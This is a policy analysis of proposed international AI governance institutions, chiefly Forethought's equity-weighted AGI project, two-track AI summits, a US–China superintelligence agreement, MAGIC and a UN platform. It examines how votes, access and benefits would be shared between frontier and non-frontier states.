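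Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute says poorer states in 2026 must choose to "accept this patron or that one". Europe, by contrast, has ASML, a large market and capital it can use to pursue an alternative. He argues that poorer states' options depend partly on the technology. If cheap open models remain good enough, a country can build on them without joining either camp. If frontier models become far better, the country will have to rely more on whoever controls access to them.

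Schoemaker's preferred alternative is for states to pool their purchases, computing power and negotiations. In November 2025 the Smart Africa alliance set up an Africa AI Council to combine its members' resources, after a $60 billion Africa AI Fund was announced in Kigali earlier that year. He acknowledges that far more of that money has been announced than paid out.

A group of countries buying AI together could ask for terms that a small country could not get alone, such as a right to test models locally or a year's notice before a supplier cut off access. If the United States or China refused, the group could buy from the other. But its members would have to turn down private offers, and both frontier states would have strong reasons to make generous ones to the largest African markets.

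## Proposals for tiered AI institutions, tested against the evidence

Researchers have designed several AI bodies that a frontier state might be willing to join. Most would leave that state in control of nearly everything and give other states influence over a few decisions, a share of the benefits, or both. Governments have not set up any of them, so judging them means examining their rules and comparing those rules with what happened in older organisations.

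### A project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The governments would hire one or more companies to develop it, and members would need the project's permission to train very large models of their own. Forethought presents this as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

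Forethought's proposal would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany matter to the supply of chips. Forethought leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. Other states could buy equity, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion. A state that stayed out would be "in good standing" if it got permission before training any very large model and did not attack members. States that were neither members nor in good standing would lose their trade in AI.

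| Group | Equity, in percent | Votes | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes | Profits and half of the project's computing power on its territory |
| Eight other founders | 15 in total | Yes | Profits and the other half of the computing power |
| Buyers of equity | 23 | States only | Profits |
| States in good standing | 10 | Unclear | Profits, restricted access to models and a promise to respect their sovereignty |

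The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that giving other countries influence over only a few decisions can secure most of the benefits of an international project. The United States would run the project from day to day. In return for sharing influence over those few decisions, it would get foreign money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The money could matter because Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

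### What 52 percent of the equity controls

Votes would be proportional to equity. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other members together could neither pass nor block them. A two-thirds majority would be needed for major decisions, including which company to hire, what values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model, whether a state is in good standing, and how to amend the treaty.

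If every point of equity carried a vote and the eight smaller founders held 1.875 points each, the United States would need 14.7 more points to reach the 66.7 required for a major decision. The other founders would have 15 between them, so all nine together could pass anything. The 33 points held outside the founding group would not quite be enough to block them. If one of the smaller founders refused, the rest would have 65.1 points and would need about 1.5 from other states.

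But some of the equity would probably carry no votes. Companies could not vote, and the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, not for states in good standing. The draft also doesn't specify whether a two-thirds majority means two thirds of the votes cast or two thirds of all equity, which could change who holds power.

| Equity that votes | Points needed | What the United States needs besides its own 52 |
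|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 66.7 | 14.7 points, for example from all eight other founders |
| 90 points, if states in good standing have no votes | 60 | 8 points, for example from any five founders |
| 77 points, if companies buy all the equity for sale | 51.3 | Nothing |
| 67 points, if only founders vote | 44.7 | Nothing |
| 67 points, but measured against all 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 points, from all eight other founders |

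If only the founders voted, the United States could overrule all eight partners under one counting method, while any partner could veto a major decision under the other. If states in good standing had no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points for sale to give the United States two thirds of the votes cast, enough for control. Most companies worth more than $1 trillion are American, so American companies could strengthen their government's position by buying shares that carry no votes.

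### The founders' rule and the kill switches

Forethought's summary of the plan includes another safeguard for the smaller founders, which is that at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree to any major decision. Any four of the eight smaller founders could then block a decision with only 7.5 points of equity between them, however the project counted votes. The draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share, so the smaller founders would have to insist on the rule before signing.

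The founders' rule would do nothing for states outside the founding group. If states in good standing had no votes, the United States and any five other founders would hold 61.4 points, more than the 60 they needed. Any coalition that satisfied the founders' rule would therefore also win the weighted vote, so the states that had bought equity could never change the result. Even if China bought all 23 points and held a quarter of the votes, it would have no more power than Luxembourg had in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers before 1973.

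Equity would be expensive too. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. For a $1 trillion training run, that share would cost more than $10 billion, which exceeds the yearly output of the Gambia or Liberia. If the founders divided their 15 points in proportion to economic size, New Zealand would not qualify either.

The plan also gives the smaller founders physical control, which votes at the IMF or the IAEA do not. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding states would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock the whole without two thirds of them. These measures are relevant to the hardest test of influence, which is whether a frontier state carries out a decision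 it dislikes. If one government could use a switch alone, New Zealand would have far more power over the project than its share of the equity would indicate. However, the draft treaty does not mention the switches or the divided model.

It is also unclear whether the treaty would have helped Britain in June 2026. The draft classifies deploying a model as a major decision but does not classify withdrawing one already in use. If withdrawal counted as ordinary business, it would need only a simple majority, and the United States could cut off its partners with its own votes alone.

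The treaty would be an interim arrangement, as Intelsat's was. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Europe gained from waiting in the 1960s because its position was improving. Under this treaty, waiting could favour the United States, which might need foreign researchers and money much less once it had AGI. The smaller founders would do better to schedule the negotiation of permanent terms before then.

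### Feasibility and fairness

Forethought concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. It thinks the likely alternative is American domination without partners. A UN-led project would be more legitimate but harder to achieve.

Another objection to weighting votes by investment is that AI depends on more than money. In a joint statement quoted by Third World Network, two coalitions of Southern organisations say that communities in the South provide "the scaffolding for the AI economy and society" without the power to shape it. Forethought's formula would give no votes for data or labour, and its only credit for chips is founder status for four supplier states.

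One weakness of the feasibility argument is that the United States already gets some of what the project offers without sharing any votes. For example, the Netherlands restricts ASML's sales to China, and the UAE finances American data centres. Forethought answers that governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close. Other states might then threaten to withhold chips, close their markets or build a rival project, and the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little. That is plausible, but Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as another technology like electricity. In that case the project would appeal to them mainly as a way to share costs, and American companies have so far found investors without it.

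### Whether access can replace a vote

For most countries, the project's main offer is the package for states in good standing. These states would together hold 10 percent of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 150 states qualified, one with 1 percent of their combined population would hold about 0.08 percent of all equity and would receive about $83 million if the project paid out $100 billion in profits. A 0.08 percent share of the vote would give that state almost no influence, so a poor government might sensibly prefer the money and the access.

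*Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) proposes three approaches to increasing voice and access together for the "Global AI Majority", meaning mainly the people of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe.

Interest alignment means finding arrangements that benefit both frontier states and the countries now excluded. For example, a developer might gain customers while a health ministry gains a diagnostic tool. Participatory architecture means building institutions in which the excluded countries take part, and the paper recommends strengthening regional bodies so that these countries have more say. Safety assurance means widening access while addressing the security concerns of frontier states, which restrict AI partly because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. One option the paper evaluates is structured access,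 which lets users send requests to a model without holding a copy of it.

A frontier state could adopt interest alignment and safety assurance while ignoring participatory architecture. The American agreement with the UAE served both sides' interests but did not establish shared decision-making. Structured access can reduce a country's independence, since whoever runs the model can switch it off. Of the three approaches, only participatory architecture would give excluded countries any influence, and frontier states have the least reason to offer it unprompted.

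A later proposal, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on benefits. It combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology along with training, and preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. As in the nuclear bargain, states would receive help with the technology while everyone tried to keep its most dangerous uses from spreading.

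Frontier states might also use such benefits to spread their own rules. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists several geopolitical motives for sharing, including making access conditional on adopting common governance frameworks and winning support for American approaches to AI. Both would give the frontier state influence over the recipient. A country whose hospitals depended on the models could end up enforcing safety rules it had no part in writing.

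The value of access therefore depends on who can take it away. In Forethought's project, members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a state was still in good standing. A state without votes could lose its income, its access to models and its promise of protection in a single decision. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* similarly argues that access should not rely too heavily on American or Chinese control, even though those two countries have the most to share. Publishing model weights would address this concern for existing models. For closed models, a contract requiring a year's notice and an independent arbitrator would help.

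With protection of that kind, access could replace a vote on how to distribute benefits, but not a vote on safety. A country that used no frontier AI could still suffer an attack prepared with a model released elsewhere, and access to that model would not give it a say in the release.

### Two tracks for the AI summits

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) apply tiers to a much looser body by dividing each summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would deal with the most advanced AI, possibly with leading companies as observers. In Track 2, a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

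The paper suggests 16 possible members for Track 1: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU and its member states would have six places, while Africa and Latin America would have none. Thirteen of the governments that Britain invited to Bletchley Park in 2023, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, would lose their part in the main discussion.

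Track 1 members would set their own agenda and choose the hosts from among themselves. Under the proposal, hosting would rotate between regions "when feasible", with Track 1 countries in each region bidding for it. On the suggested list, no country in Africa or Latin America could bid, and neither could Switzerland, the host of the next summit. Non-frontier states would lose the most effective right they have had at the summits, which is to host one and choose its theme.

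Membership would depend on criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent, and "established or developing regulatory frameworks". A generous reading of the last criterion could admit Brazil or Kenya. But the criteria are unweighted, and if the core group applied them itself, it could use their vagueness as the IAEA Board has used the vagueness of "most advanced".

Velasco and colleagues argue that a small group can reach agreements faster, and that poorer countries already take part in global institutions on broader AI issues. The early summits lend some support to the first claim. Companies from several continents, including Chinese ones, made safety commitments at Seoul, where governments kept to the same short guest list as at Bletchley. The second claim is weaker, because the UN bodies open to poorer countries have no say over advanced models. This division of subjects also implies that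 these countries have more to contribute on the benefits of AI than on its dangers, though Costa Rica's experience of ransomware suggests otherwise.

The core group would gain no power to bind its members. The paper proposes no voting rule, and each host would still make the final decision on its summit's results. The 14 members of Track 1 other than the United States and China would mainly gain a permanent place and a share in setting the agenda.

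The organisers have since moved in the opposite direction, adding countries and broadening the subject at each summit. Hickok and colleagues want the needs of the Global Majority to remain on the core agenda in Switzerland, which would be harder with a separate second track.

### Agreements led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two frontier states, the United States and China, lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. The council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The paper argues that a small council reflects who holds power and would respond faster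 than a larger one.

The agreement would address the problem that neither frontier state wants to restrain itself alone. Other states would begin with no vote, even though the agreement is meant to ensure that they don't advance AI either. Their best chance to gain a vote would come before they signed. States with large data centres or chip factories could ask for a seat as a condition of joining, much as non-nuclear states bargained over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state without such leverage could refuse to sign, but it would have little to withhold.

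An older proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), tried to include everyone. It would give a single secure facility a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else and keep AI chips from states that refused to join. Because openness conflicts with security, the paper proposed broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the research. The consortium would vet findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

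MAGIC would have shared its benefits equally among members, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments, which cost little to pass on. States on the sidelines were also supposed to be able to "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but the paper contained no voting rule that would let them do so. It explicitly set aside political feasibility.

Designs like the consortium's age quickly. Its suggested limit on training outside the consortium was 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ that Forethought chose less than three years later. Whoever can change such a limit has great power over all members. The MAGIC paper expected the limit to fall over time as training became more efficient, but did not specify who would lower it.

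### A UN platform with hearings

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposed a very different framework in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the* (2025). Two people led the paper, one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one from the University of Cambridge, with contributors from many organisations, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. It calls for a UN platform, mandated by the General Assembly, that could set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority". International conventions might gradually make some duties binding.

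The framework sorts risks, rather than states, into tiers. Experts would handle routine risks, specialised organisations would handle sector-specific ones, and national representatives or senior leaders would discuss those that could affect whole systems. The UN's scientific panel would help classify the risks. Every state would remain formally equal, but a state that could influence the classification might prevent its peers from discussing an awkward subject.

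Duties would still differ between countries. The most technologically advanced developers would have to assess and manage the risks of frontier models, while "affected parties" would have the right to supervise them. A hearing would also examine whether the process behind each major decision had been representative and transparent. Neither the chapter on representation nor the plan for the UN platform assigns seats or votes, so it is unclear who could demand a hearing or whether a decision would have to wait for the outcome.

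A General Assembly mandate would give non-frontier states plenty of influence over the platform's agenda, since they have most of the votes there. Getting frontier states to carry out decisions would be much harder. To discourage violations and withdrawals, the framework would assess countries' participation and link the results to their international reputation. The United States has recently left the Paris Agreement and the Green Climate Fund despite wide criticism, which suggests a poor assessment would have little effect on it.

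The framework also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which have hurt China more than most countries. Many developing countries make the same complaint. But it would also place the heaviest safety duties on leading developers, some of which are Chinese, and China has yet to accept such duties from any international body.

### Proposals from middle powers and developing countries

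Non-frontier governments have mostly called for stronger oversight without specifying who would exercise it. In September 2026, as the UN General Assembly met, 21 countries pressed for tougher control of the most powerful AI systems. They included the Netherlands but not the United States or China, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

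Two think tanks want middle powers to organise themselves first. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but together they can preserve a meaningful degree of choice. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help bring them together. Such a group could improve its members' terms in almost any of these designs. Forethought's plan begins with a small coalition of democracies that strikes a deal with the United States. If the eight smaller founders agreed beforehand not to sign without the founders' rule, they would probably get it. However, a coalition of rich states might not ask for anything for poorer ones.

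The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a multi-year programme for the wider UN membership with six outcomes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier AI and another for capacity and access. Having both in one programme could help developing countries, which might support common testing in return for firm commitments on access. But they would have to insist that both frameworks be finished together. Otherwise they could repeat the Uruguay Round, in which they accepted enforceable duties in return for unenforceable promises.

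Shortly before the first Dialogue, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) wrote in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that it is easy to declare that AI must benefit all of humanity. They asked whether the meeting would produce institutions to back this up, built on the participation of the global majority as well as the powerful. The Dialogue fell short by that standard, because it ended with a summary that governments had no vote on.

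### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) says that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing become too serious to ignore. Forethought similarly wants detailed plans ready in case political opinion changes suddenly.

Under another Forethought proposal, the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, and would invite other nations to draft treaties. Forethought is unsure whether enforcement would work. The one-month deadline would also be a serious problem for states with few specialists. The Basel Committee's new members had far more time, and most still had little effect on its standards.

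A crisis could therefore produce an agreement while reducing most states' influence over it. Stone similarly argues in his work on the IMF that leading states take informal control when their interests are most urgent. Non-frontier states would have to agree on their common demands before a crisis, since they would probably spend a month of emergency talks reacting to American drafts.

### The most valuable rule change in each design

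Each design has one gap that limits non-frontier states more than its other gaps do. For each design, the table gives the rule that would do most to close that gap.

| Design | Main gap | Rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's AGI project | States outside the founding group cannot block anything | Major decisions also need a majority of those states |
| Two-track summits | Regions outside Track 1 cannot set its agenda | Each missing region elects members of Track 1 |
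| US–Chinese superintelligence agreement | Other states have no vote at the start | They elect part of the Executive Council, and decisions need some of those votes |
| MAGIC | Members have no defined power over the research | A vote of all members must approve each new release |
| World Internet Conference's UN platform | Nobody has a defined right to demand a hearing | A fixed number of states can call one, and the decision waits for it |
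| Forethought's one-month convention | The pause ends whether or not states agree | The pause lasts until a fixed number of states accept a treaty |

Frontier states would find the change to the summits easiest to accept. Summit declarations are voluntary, and regional elections already fill most seats on the IAEA Board. Kenya or Brazil would help set the agenda without being able to stop an American or Chinese model.

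The longer pause would be the hardest to obtain. Other states could prolong it by refusing to sign, and every extra month would cost American developers money and might end their lead over China. The United States might accept the pause only with a final deadline, which would restore much of the American government's original advantage.

In Forethought's project, requiring a second majority, among the outside states, for every major decision would let 76 of those 150 states stop the deployment of a model for which the United States had paid more than half the cost. The United States would almost certainly refuse. It might accept the requirement if it applied only to deciding whether a state has lost its good standing and whether to amend the treaty. Those decisions would not delay a model, but they could determine whether the outside states kept the access they had been promised.
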